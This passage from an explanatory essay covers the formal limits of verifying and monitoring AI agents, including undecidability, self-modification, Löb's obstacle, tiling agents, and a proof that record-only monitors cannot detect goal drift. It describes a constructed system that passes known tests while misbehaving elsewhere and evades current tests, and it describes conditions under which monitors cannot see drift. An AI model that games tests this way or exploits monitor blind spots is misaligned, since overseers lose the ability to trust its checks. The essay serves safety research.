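Spivack states his theorem only for internal certifiers and writes that it does not constrain what external verification can achieve. But the proof works equally well for external certifiers, because D only has to run a copy of the certifier. A company could prevent attackers from writing D by keeping its verifier's code secret, but D would still be a possible program, and the verifier would still fail on it.

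A corollary to Li and colleagues' theorem extends the limit to groups of verifiers. Suppose several firms each run a verifier, and a coordinating program combines their verdicts. A single computer could simulate the whole arrangement, so it faces the same limit as a single certifier. In his abstracts, Spivack reaches a similar result, which he calls a meta-barrier: if a group of verifiers and its rules for combining verdicts count as one system, that system cannot certify everything about itself.

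Li and colleagues point out that any source of answers that made total certification possible for their class of systems could also be used to solve the halting problem. This applies to human reviewers too, even though they are not programs. Anyone who expects human judgment to make total certification possible therefore needs a separate argument that people can do what no computer can.

Spivack also argues for outside evaluation. He models verifiers that are right about the claims they cover and give no verdict on the rest, and proves that a group can certify more than its best member only if its members cover different claims. For example, if one verifier covers claims 1, 2 and 3 and another covers claims 3 and 4, together they cover four claims. Two copies of the first would still cover only three. He concludes that external, diverse evaluation is structurally necessary. The proof supports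 only the need for diversity, since one agent could run both verifiers internally and cover the same four claims.

The halting problem alone therefore gives no reason to prefer outside checks to inside ones. Better reasons depend on what an outside checker can see and control. For example, an engineer can read a server's disk on a clean machine.

### Real computers are finite

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it receives no outside input, follows fixed rules and runs for more than 2^m steps, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle forever. Running it for that long therefore shows whether it will ever stop. For one megabit of memory, however, 2^m has about 300,000 digits.

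Melo and colleagues accept that finiteness alone doesn't help in practice, and they propose building AI systems that always stop within a manageable number of steps, such as 2^80. Many neural networks already do a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input and then stop. Suppose every input is L bits long, and a second program, the judge function, decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A verifier can then run the network on all 2^L inputs and submit every output to the judge. This procedure always finishes with the right answer, but it is far too slow for a language model. At 8 bits per character, a ten-character prompt has 2^80 possible values and a hundred-character prompt has about 10^241.

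Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to put the judge inside the system. The judge checks each output from the network, and the system replaces any output it rejects with a safe substitute, so nobody has to predict what the network will do. The retailer could use such a filter to block any deployment that fails its tests. But the filter can only block what its judge rejects, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty. A filter that only runs the tests would let through an update that passed them all but changed what customers pay.

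The halting problem returns with agents because they run a model in a loop that might never end, even though each call to the model does. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a utility function in which the penalty for running longer eventually exceeds any possible reward. Unlike the counter, this method works only if the system actually maximises that utility, which is part of what a verifier would have to establish.

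They also say that once halting is decidable for a system, its other behavioural properties are decidable too. This is true if the inputs are also limited in length, as in the neural-network example, but not in general. For example, suppose a program reads a number n, runs some program M for n steps, and prints 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program finishes on every input, but it prints 1 for some n if and only if M eventually stops, so no general procedure can decide whether programs of this kind ever print 1. A fixed limit on the total number of steps also solves this problem, because an agent that stops after a million steps can read only a limited amount of input.

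### Gumbau's reply

Gumbau Mezquita replies that finiteness does not make verification possible, and relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as towns and the roads that join them. A logical sentence like "every town has a road to another town" is true in some structures and false in others. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide, for every such sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

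The proof translates the run of a program M into a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. It constructs a sentence stating that each row follows from the previous one by M's rules and that M eventually stops. Some finite grid satisfies this sentence if and only if M stops. A procedure that decided whether a sentence is true in at least one finite structure would therefore decide whether M stops. So would a procedure that decided whether a sentence is true in all finite structures, because a sentence is true in no finite structure if and only if its negation is true in all of them. Each grid is finite, but there is no limit on how large it can be.

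Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, but he accepts that an exhaustive search can decide the question for any one fixed configuration. His reply therefore rules out a single verifier for finite machines of every size, but not a verifier for one particular deployed system. The retailer's server has a fixed amount of memory, and even the set of all servers with at most a terabyte is finite.

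He argues that the retailer would still need the universal guarantee, because an agent that modifies itself might move to a configuration nobody has checked. But a machine with fixed hardware has finitely many states, and these include every version the agent could turn itself into. The argument works only if the agent can keep acquiring memory without limit, for example by renting more servers.

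Gumbau Mezquita's other objection concerns the computation needed to check a safety specification. He argues that if the specification comes from a sufficiently rich logical language, checking it on even one fixed finite structure can, in the worst case, be as hard as the hardest problems in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists generally believe that the time needed to solve the hardest of these problems grows faster than any fixed power of their size. He adds that this does not make every specification intractable.

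That qualification matters because developers can often choose what to specify. Gumbau Mezquita illustrates the difficulty with chess, which has about 10^44 positions, too many for any computer to examine. But a chess player can prove without examining them that a bishop always stays on the colour it starts on, since every diagonal move preserves the colour. How hard a system is to verify depends on the property as well as on the number of states. For the billing agent, "never writes to the refunds service" may be much easier to verify than "always chooses the best available fix".

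### Answering "don't know"

A total certifier must always finish, always be right, and never decline to answer. Certifiers become possible if they are allowed to decline. One could spend an hour running the program and looking for a proof like the one about even numbers. It would answer "no" if the program prints a 1, "yes" if it finds a proof, and "don't know" if the hour ends with neither. Compilers that check for type errors make a similar compromise, rejecting some harmless programs so that they never accept a program with certain faults.

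A retailer could use such a certifier by deploying only the systems it approves, but some safe and useful systems would then never be deployed. Proof-carrying code requires a system to supply a proof of safety before it acts. Gumbau Mezquita makes the same objection to it, that the system would have to forgo any safe action whose proof was too complex for the checker.

Another way to ask for less is to ask only about a fixed period. Li and colleagues note that anyone can check their goal-switching systems over such a period by simulating them. To find out whether a system will keep its goal for the next million steps, a certifier can simulate those steps. The manager needs an answer only for Monday to Thursday. However, Li and colleagues assume a fixed environment, whereas the billing agent's actions depend on messages and web pages that have not arrived yet. A simulation therefore covers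 only one of the many ways the agent's week could go.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues against practical schemes that test a system on a limited set of inputs. For any such scheme that passes a system when all the observed behaviour is correct, he constructs a system that behaves well on the tested inputs and badly on all others. He then has the system change over time so that it always evades the current tests. The construction works because the designer knows the tests in advance. If the tester instead draws inputs at random after the system is fixed, a system that misbehaves on one request in a hundred has less than a 1 percent chance of passing 500 tests. Passing is therefore evidence that the system misbehaves less often than that, though it does not rule out rarer failures.

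He also claims that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour. This is true of a verifier that only observes outputs. But the proof that the loop prints only even numbers is based on the program's text, so it covers all of the infinitely many outputs in a few lines.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

If an agent can change its own code, a property verified now may not survive the next change. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns any program's text into the text of its successor. He assumes that if two programs behave alike, their successors also behave alike. He also assumes that the rule sometimes turns a program with the desired property into one without it, and that a program that does nothing lacks the property, as does its successor.

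Under these assumptions, he proves that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program keeps its status, meaning that it and its successor both have the desired property or both lack it. The proof treats "keeps its status under this rule" as a behavioural property. The program that does nothing has this new property and a program that loses the desired property does not, so Rice's theorem applies.

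From this he infers that even when someone knows that the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be. This does not follow, as his own example shows. The desired property there is "finishes on every input", and the rule produces a successor that copies the old program on input 0 and runs forever on every other input. No successor has the property, so an algorithm that always answers "no" correctly predicts the next version. It is still undecidable whether the current version has the property, but that is what he assumes is known.

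A weaker claim does hold. Under some rules for self-modification, no certifier can decide in every case whether the successor is safe, even if it knows that the current version is. Suppose that printing 1 is the only harmful act, and consider programs that never print 1 and that print the text of another program M when given the input 0. The rule gives each one a successor that obtains that text, runs M, and prints 1 if M stops. Every current version is harmless, but its successor is harmless only if M never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every M.

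Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate only once its behaviour has stopped changing, but his theorem's assumptions exclude rules of modification that never break the certified property. For example, suppose the loop that adds 2 in each round replaces itself with one that adds 4, then one that adds 6, and so on. Its behaviour changes with every version, but one short proof shows that no version ever prints 1. Gumbau Mezquita says that restricting a system to permitted kinds of modification can avoid the theorem, though this reduces the system's ability to improve.

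Spivack's theorem about self-improvement is similarly limited. He proves that no system of the kind he describes can correctly judge every possible modification of itself, and infers that no version can guarantee that the next one is safe. But an agent only needs to judge the upgrade it is considering. It can install that upgrade if it finds a proof of safety, and otherwise keep its current code. A separate problem, connected with Gödel's theorems, is whether the agent should trust a proof about a successor that reasons the same way it does.

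### Checking that rules are consistent

A procedure that always finishes may still take too long to be useful. Young (2025) argues in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* that this limits how well an AI system can verify its own interpretation of the rules it has to follow.

Young's example is a system with three principles, each of which has two possible readings. "Be helpful" can mean providing what users request or serving their best interests. "Be honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Protect privacy" can mean not sharing data externally or not recording conversations. Two constraints connect them:

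- If "helpful" means providing what users request, "privacy" cannot mean not recording conversations, because the system needs the conversation history.
- If "honest" means correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving users' best interests.

There are eight combinations of readings. If "helpful" means serving users' best interests, both constraints are satisfied and all four combinations of readings for the other two principles are possible. If it means providing what users request, "honest" can only mean not stating falsehoods and "privacy" can only mean not sharing data. Five of the eight combinations are therefore consistent.

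With n ambiguous terms there are 2^n combinations, and Young proves that deciding whether any of them is consistent is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of "true" or "false" to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition has three parts, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Young turns each variable into an ambiguous term, its two truth values into the term's two readings, and each condition into a constraint. A consistent reading then exists if and only if the conditions have a solution. Any fast method for interpreting rules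 of this kind would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The three-principle example does not illustrate this difficulty, because each of its constraints connects only two terms. Fast methods exist for such constraints, even with thousands of principles. The proof needs constraints that each connect three terms.

A system can respond quickly to a complicated set of rules and still verify them completely, although Young suggests, as a practical test, that it cannot. NP-completeness concerns how the time needed for the worst cases grows with the number of terms, and a computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations for twenty terms very quickly. Developers can also search for a consistent reading before releasing the system and store it, so the system needs only the fast check. Young also recommends writing rules with few connections between them to avoid the hard cases.

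The proof hardly depends on the idea of a "self," which enters because Young's problem includes a statement that its own terms have a consistent interpretation. Without that statement, the problem is to decide whether a set of rules has a consistent interpretation, which is exactly as hard. A lawyer or a separate AI system examining the same rules would face the same search.

A consistent reading may not be the intended one. Young therefore proposes a stricter test, which requires all the consistent readings to agree on the terms that matter for safety. The three-principle example fails because its five consistent readings disagree about every term. In such cases, Young recommends that the system stop or ask a human operator which reading is intended.

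## Whether a reasoner can prove itself trustworthy

An agent that installs an upgrade only after proving it safe will eventually consider a successor that follows the same rule. To approve that successor, the agent has to rely on proofs the successor has not found yet. Two theorems of mathematical logic, one by Gödel and one by Martin Löb, limit how far it can rely on them.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

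A formal system is a set of axioms in a precise language, with rules for deriving further sentences from them. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a program can check any proof line by line. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and mathematical induction on the whole numbers.

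A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. An inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

Numbers can encode the text of a proof, so a system that includes Peano arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Let S be such a system, with axioms that a program can list. In 1931, Gödel proved that if S is consistent, S does not prove that S is consistent (the second incompleteness theorem). In 1955, Löb proved that if S proves "if S proves A, then A" for some sentence A, then S proves A (Löb's theorem).

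*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's theorem is a special case of Löb's. When A is 0 = 1, which is false, "if S proves A, then A" amounts to "S does not prove 0 = 1", which means that S is consistent. If S proves this, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that S can prove equivalent to "if S proves L, then A". The quine technique supplies such a sentence. Suppose that S proves "if S proves A, then A". S can then reason as follows:

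1. If S proves L, then S also proves the equivalent sentence "if S proves L, then A".
2. If S proves L, then S proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical.
3. So if S proves L, then S proves A.
4. By the supposition, if S proves A, then A. So if S proves L, then A.
5. Step 4 is equivalent to L, so S has now proved L.
6. S can check that proof, so it proves "S proves L". Together with step 4, this gives A.

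The argument needs only three assumptions about provability: S can combine the things it proves, it can prove that each of its theorems is a theorem, and it can prove that it can always do this. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, make the same assumptions about what an agent knows or believes. Those logics become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two alternatives that avoid the problem.

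### An agent that considers running a copy of itself

Suppose the retailer builds a version of the billing agent that acts only after proving, in a system S, that the action is safe, meaning that customer records stay intact. S consists of PA and a description of the company's servers. The agent considers starting an exact copy of itself on a second server to share the work. Starting the copy is an action, so the agent must first prove in S that everything the copy does will be safe.

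The agent knows the copy's rule, because it follows the same one. It tries this argument:

1. The copy will take an action only if it has found a proof in S that the action is safe.
2. So if the copy takes an action, S proves that the action is safe.
3. So if the copy takes an action, the action is safe.

To get from step 2 to step 3, the agent needs the premise "if S proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action the copy might take. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this premise only for actions it can already prove safe. If S could prove it for every action, S would prove every action safe, including deleting the customer records. S would then be inconsistent, because it can also prove that deleting them is unsafe.

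To accept whatever its successor proves on any subject, the agent would need even more, namely "if S proves A, then A" for every sentence A, including 0 = 1. S would then prove every sentence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", which can approve successors like themselves again and again, as identical tiles cover a floor. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adapts several of their examples. In one, a machine builds an assistant whose only job is to prove theorems in S. When the assistant reports that it has proved the sentence the machine was waiting for, the machine learns only that the sentence is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed. The machine has the same difficulty with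 its own reasoning, because it may have a short proof that another proof exists when that other proof is too long for any computer to write out.

The obstacle prevents the agent from trusting a copy's reasoning in general, but the agent can still prove particular facts about the copy. For example, if the copy's server has no write access to customer records, the agent can prove that the copy will never damage them, whatever the copy proves or does.

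Löb's theorem can even help two programs trust each other. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that plays a two-player game. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads the other player's source code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. When two copies of FairBot play each other, PA proves "if PA proves that both cooperate, then both cooperate", because finding the proof makes them cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that both cooperate, and they do. The theorem doesn't help the copied billing agent in this way, because a proof that deleting the records is safe would not make it safe.

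### Systems that trust weaker systems, and other rules for acting

One way round the obstacle is to let an agent trust only successors that use a weaker system. If PA is level 0, level 1 is PA plus the axiom "if PA proves A, then A" for every A, level 2 adds the corresponding axioms for level 1, and so on. A level-5 agent can approve a level-4 successor, which can approve a level-3 one, but a level-0 agent cannot approve any successor on these grounds. A chain as long as Holloran's 750 coding sessions would have to start at level 749 or above.

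A programmer can write down the axioms for level one billion almost as easily as those for level 5, so the number of levels is not much of a practical problem. The more serious problem is that an agent cannot rely on the proofs of another agent at its own level, or on its own later proofs. Each successor therefore has to reason in a weaker system than its predecessor, although people usually build successors to be better.

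Another of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's proposals lets every agent use the same system, which contains a symbol κ for some unspecified whole number. Its trust axiom is that if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1. Suppose each agent must prove "no harm in the next κ steps" before it acts. From the successor's proof, the agent can conclude that the successor will do no harm in its first κ − 1 steps. The agent's own harmless step brings the total to κ. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the system never proves that κ is greater than 0.

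This works for a goal like "never damage the records", which an agent can meet one step at a time. It works less well for a goal with no deadline, like "finish the update eventually". *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes what happens when agents trust their future selves on such goals without a reason. In the procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button at some point. Every day it concludes that it can leave the job to tomorrow's self, so it never presses the button. Such agents tend to be consistent but hold some false beliefs.

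A simpler remedy is to change the rule for acting. Weaver considers a machine that may act on A if it has proved either A or "S proves A". This rule resolves both the case of the assistant and the case of the proof too long to write out. The trust in S then comes from the programmers, who chose the rule because they believe S is sound.

The new rule still leaves gaps. The machine might prove "either A is true or S proves A", which ought to be enough but matches neither condition. It might also prove that S proves A(n) for each number n, but be unable to prove that A(n) is true for all n. The copied billing agent has this second problem, since it knows that S proves each of the copy's actions safe but can't prove that all of them are safe.

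To close these gaps, Weaver adds a predicate meaning "assertible", roughly "there is a perfect rational justification for this", and lets the machine act on sentences it has proved assertible. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. It avoids contradiction by giving up two familiar principles. It cannot generally infer A from "A is assertible", and it cannot assume that every sentence is either assertible or not. Weaver proves that no false sentence of arithmetic ever becomes assertible if S is sound, so anyone relying on the enlarged system has to trust S first.

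### Trust by degrees

An agent can also settle for high probability instead of proof. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a system can assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities, and know its own assignments to any precision short of exact. If the system knew its probabilities exactly, it could not consistently assign one to the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 0.5". With a value below 0.5, it would be certain that the sentence is true and should raise the probability to 1. With a value of 0.5 or more, it would be certain that the sentence is false and should lower the probability to 0. In their construction the probability is 0.5, but the system is certain only that the value is extremely close to 0.5, so it can't tell whether the value is below 0.5. No computer can carry out this construction.

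*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. A computer can run it, but far too slowly for practical use. The method treats the probabilities as prices in a market where simple trading programs bet on the sentences. It sets the prices so that no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

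The resulting reasoner, a logical inductor, comes to trust its future beliefs. Even if it now thinks a sentence unlikely, it gives the sentence a probability of at least 0.95 on the assumption that its future self will give it more than 0.95. Paradoxes are an exception. One example is a sentence stating that the future self will give that same sentence a probability below 0.5. On the assumption that the future probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, and the inductor gives it a very low probability. On the assumption that the future probability is extremely close to 0.5, the inductor gives it roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the present self only limited-precision access to the future self's beliefs.

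These guarantees apply only in the long run, and an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They also cover only beliefs, so the billing agent could correctly expect its later self to judge facts well and still have no assurance about what it will do with them.

Other papers make smaller claims. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers it plausible that a program that estimates quantities from incomplete arguments could trust itself without being blocked by Löb's theorem, but nobody has yet specified such a program well enough to check. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact self-verification for self-improving systems and aims instead for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

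### Agents that have no wish to change themselves

Demski has since worked on agents that choose the action with the highest expected benefit and need no proof before acting. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them.

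The paper studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at the start. If the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour, it gains nothing by modifying itself, because it could have included the same behaviour in the plan. Demski and colleagues find this version unsatisfying because an agent that has planned everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

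In a second version, the agent chooses each action when the situation arises. The main theorem shows that, under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent knows the rule its later self will use to make decisions, but not what those decisions will be. This is much closer to the manager's position, and to that of an agent with a more capable successor.

The assumptions are demanding. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot trigger further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. In a January 2026 post, *understanding trust project update*, Demski reports a small improvement in a follow-up paper,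 which allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation.

Later in 2026, *what comes with cheap math* describes how Demski and Anson Berns used Claude Opus 4.8 to study when one logical inductor should trust another, with people and AI systems in mind. The model wrote its proofs in Lean, which guarantees that each proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement matches the English explanation. Demski had already found several large gaps between the two.

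More basically, a tiling theorem can show that a property will last, but the manager still needs someone to establish that the agent had the right properties at the start. An agent that wants to export customer records may not want to change that goal.

### Systems that prove their own consistency

Some formal systems are too weak for Gödel's theorem to cover. The logician Dan Willard constructed systems that prove their own consistency and still express a good deal of arithmetic. They treat subtraction and division as basic operations, and they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Without that fact, they cannot carry out all the reasoning about their own proofs that Gödel's argument requires.

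Willard's systems can prove their own consistency because they include an axiom which states, in effect, that no contradiction follows from the system's axioms, including this one. The proof therefore does little more than cite that axiom. Adding a similar axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem. Willard had to use ordinary mathematics from outside his weaker systems to show that they remain consistent with the axiom added. An engineer would also find the systems awkward to use, because reasoning about programs constantly relies on multiplication.

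Sergei Artemov, another logician, argues that PA can prove its own consistency if mathematicians state consistency differently. Gödel stated it as a single sentence about all proofs: no proof in PA ends in a contradiction. Artemov states it as a series of statements, one for each proof. He describes a procedure that takes any proof in PA and produces a second proof, also in PA, that the first contains no contradiction. PA can also prove that the procedure always works.

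The main objection to Artemov is that he has replaced the statement of consistency with a weaker one. Weaver shows how easily a system S can establish something similar. S can reason that, for any number g, it proves that g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. If g does not encode one, a finite check confirms this, so S can prove it. If g does encode one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including that g does not encode one. Artemov's procedure is more informative than this, but Weaver's reasoning shows that S could prove every case and still be inconsistent. A reader must already trust S to conclude from its proofs that each case is true.

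### Turing's ordinal logics

If a system cannot prove its own consistency, someone can add its consistency as an axiom. The new system cannot prove its own consistency either, so the process repeats. Turing studied the resulting sequences of systems in his doctoral work in the late 1930s, and Li and colleagues begin their argument for outside references with them.

The systems are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. System ω combines all the systems with finite numbers, and ω is the first infinite ordinal (ordinals extend counting beyond the finite numbers). Adding the statement that system ω is consistent gives system ω + 1, and the sequence continues. A program has to produce each system's axioms, so each ordinal needs a notation, which is code the program uses to build up to that stage.

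Turing proved that if a checkable property holds for every whole number, the statement that it does becomes provable at some stage. Goldbach's conjecture is a statement of this form. As Li and colleagues explain, Solomon Feferman later extended the result to all true statements of arithmetic by adding a stronger principle at each step.

This result depends on choosing the right notation for an ordinal, so extending the sequence of systems is not enough by itself to escape incompleteness. The same ordinal has many notations, and they lead to systems with different theorems. Turing's proof chooses a notation for ω + 1 that is valid only if the statement in question is true, so anyone who recognises that the notation is valid has already recognised that the statement is true. No program can always tell valid notations from invalid ones. Turing called following rules "ingenuity" and recognising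 a valid notation "intuition".

Li and colleagues compare Turing's intuition to the reference information that a monitor needs from outside its own record. The comparison usefully illustrates how a rule-governed process can depend on an input that its rules do not justify. It doesn't show that people can supply the input reliably, because Turing did not prove that human intuition always picks out the valid notations. It also doesn't apply directly to the billing agent, because the information the manager lacks is usually an ordinary fact, such as where "billing-live" now points, that a program with access to the right server could look up.

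### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A recent theorem concerns the people who trust a system rather than the system's trust in itself. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have three properties at once. They define them as follows:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct, though it may decline to answer.
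- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, it has some chance of solving that problem too.

Let A be a system that judges whether programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that takes another program P and a record T, which is supposed to list every step A took in judging P. G works like this:

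1. If T is not a genuine record of A judging P, stop.
2. If T does not end with the verdict "P always stops", stop.
3. Otherwise, run P on the pair (P, T) and output something different from P's output.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it reaches step 3 only when P always stops. But an accurate A can never output the verdict that G always stops. If it did, someone could give G its own text and the record of that verdict. G would then have to run itself on the same input and output something different from its own output, which is impossible. So anyone who assumes A is accurate has a short proof that G always stops, even though A itself has to output "don't know".

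The paper extends the result in several ways. One version covers whether a program ever enters a harmful state. In another, A has a time limit and must assess a program that keeps running for T steps. There is a short proof that the program does so, but A cannot establish this without running for almost T steps itself. In a third version, A gives probabilities that may be off by as much as 0.25. A then always declines to answer about some program that stops with a probability of at least 99 percent.

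The human advantage comes from the definitions. The human's proof assumes that A is accurate, and it fails if A is not. A second AI system could give the same proof by making the same assumption, and someone could write a similar program about the verdicts of a particular person. The theorem therefore separates a system from anyone who trusts it, human or AI. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they acknowledge that a system could fail on such problems and still solve a vast number of interesting ones.

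### What a proof of consistency would be worth

Suppose Gödel had been wrong and the cautious billing agent could prove in S that S is consistent. The manager would learn very little from the proof. An inconsistent S proves every sentence, including the sentence that S is consistent, so the agent could produce such a proof whether or not S was consistent. She would have no reason to believe the proof unless she already trusted S, in which case she would not need it.

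A proof in a weaker system that she already trusted would be worth more. The mathematician David Hilbert hoped to justify all of mathematics this way, starting from simple reasoning about finite objects. Gödel's theorem rules out the plan in that form, because if S can't prove its own consistency, no weaker part of S can prove it either. Mathematicians routinely use proofs from stronger systems, but these rest on assumptions at least as open to doubt as the consistency of S.

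Consistency also does not guarantee truth. Since PA cannot prove its own consistency, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces no contradiction. An agent that reasoned in the new system would never contradict itself, but it would wrongly believe that PA is inconsistent.

Current language models are not formal systems. As *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* points out, a model has no list of axioms, and nobody has defined what its consistency would mean, so the theorems do not directly apply to it. A model can write a proof and pass it to a checker. The theorems then limit what the checker's system can prove, but not how reliable the model's own judgments are.

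The manager wants to know whether the agent's goal is still hers, which depends on how the agent's reasoning relates to the company. S describes the servers and gives "billing-live" as the address of the billing service. If someone repoints that alias, the description becomes false, but no contradiction appears in S. The agent's proofs remain valid, but they now support changes to the wrong system.

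## Why a system's own records may not show that its purpose has changed

If someone repoints the alias "billing-live" to the refunds service, an agent that can look up the address will discover the change. But suppose the agent can't look up the address, and everything it can read is the same as if the alias had not been changed. Li and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that no monitor limited to the agent's record can then determine whether the agent is still pursuing the manager's goal. This result is much simpler than the halting theorem.

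### The proof

Li and colleagues describe a run of the agent as a pair (σ, E). The record σ is everything the agent can read, which may include its own code. The environment E includes everything else that matters, such as the table that translates aliases into addresses. The goal G is the manager's standard of success.

The agent's record names its target "billing-live", and what that name refers to depends on E as well as σ. Li and colleagues call the resulting goal the operative goal. Drift is the distance between the operative goal and G, and the proof depends only on whether that distance is zero.

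A monitor certifies the system completely if it answers "no drift" for every admissible run without drift, and for no others. A run is admissible if the designers' stated assumptions about the deployment allow it. The proof then needs two assumptions:

- **A1:** Two admissible runs have the same record, but only one of them has drifted.
- **A2:** The monitor's verdict depends only on the record and on fixed settings.

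The monitor gives both runs the same verdict (A2), but they need different verdicts (A1), so the monitor is wrong about one of them.

The billing agent provides such a pair if its deployment tool reports only whether each deployment succeeded:

| | Nobody touches the alias | Someone repoints it on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Update the service at "billing-live" | The same |
| Code, notes and test results | As expected | The same |
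| Reply to each deployment | "Succeeded" | The same |
| Service that changes | Billing | Refunds |
| Correct verdict | No drift | Drift |

Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help distinguish the two runs. The monitors' results may differ from one another, but each monitor gives the same result in both runs, so any rule for combining their results does too.

The proof holds for any monitor that is a function of the record, even a function that no computer could calculate. Neither greater intelligence nor a solution to the halting problem would therefore help, but a single reliable lookup of the address would.

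### What the extra information has to do

Li and colleagues give the exact condition under which giving the monitor extra information, Z, would be enough. A correct verdict based on σ and Z exists if and only if all admissible runs with the same σ and the same Z need the same verdict. If two such runs needed different verdicts, the original proof would apply again. Otherwise, a table could list the right verdict for each combination of σ and Z. The condition doesn't guarantee that anyone can compute the table or obtain Z in time.

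A second message reading "succeeded" would not distinguish the two runs, because it would appear in both. A signed statement of which service received the change would distinguish them, but it would not help if the manager cancelled the update on Wednesday and her message never arrived. Li and colleagues' proof holds the goal fixed, but the same reasoning applies if the authorised goal can differ between runs. The agent's record and the signed statement are the same whether or not she sent the cancellation, so the monitor needs other information, such as her current instructions from a system she controls.

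"Outside" here means outside the record, whose limits the designers set in advance. If the designers let the agent query a trusted directory, the directory's reply becomes part of the record, and a monitor inside the agent can check it. Proposition 1 therefore doesn't show that a person or a separate machine must do the check. Li and colleagues accept that designers can automate checks once the necessary information is available. Their claim that human judgment is indispensable depends on a further argument about who has the authority to set goals.

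### When such pairs exist

The proof is so short that its conclusion depends almost entirely on A1. Li and colleagues say that designers have to establish A1 for each deployment, and that a goal set from outside doesn't by itself produce such a pair.

A1 is hard to satisfy because the entire record must match. If the agent ran the billing tests against the live service, the refunds service would probably fail them. Even one different error message would in principle distinguish the runs, though a monitor would still need to know what the difference meant.

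Pairs arise more easily when replies contain little information or when one system deliberately imitates another. Many companies keep a staging copy of a service, which should respond just as the live one does so that engineers can test changes safely. An agent might be unable to tell which one it had updated. Li and colleagues give the example of a complete-looking bibliography entry, which can refer to a real work or an invented one. Only a search of the literature can settle which. They cite an audit which found that about one in 277 biomedical papers early in 2026 cited a work that does not exist.

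If every conceivable run is admissible, A1 is almost always true, because a perfect simulation could produce any record. But then the manager couldn't certify anything either, because her emails and dashboards are also a record. The proposition matters in practice only when designers have reason to consider both runs plausible.

Li and colleagues list three ways to remove the ambiguity:

- **Better instruments.** The deployment tool could return the authenticated identity of the service it changed.
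- **A narrower environment.** The retailer could lock the alias from Monday to Thursday, so that the run in which someone repoints it is no longer admissible.
- **A clearer goal.** The manager could say that she wants the agent to update whatever "billing-live" points to. Neither run would then count as drift, but this is only a solution if it is what she wants.

A signed identity is only as reliable as the protection of its signing key, and a lock is only as reliable as the retailer's access controls. If an intruder defeats the lock, the certificate no longer covers the run, because the run falls outside the designers' assumptions. Self-hashing had a similar weakness, since its usefulness depended on what an intruder could control.

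### Whether probabilities help

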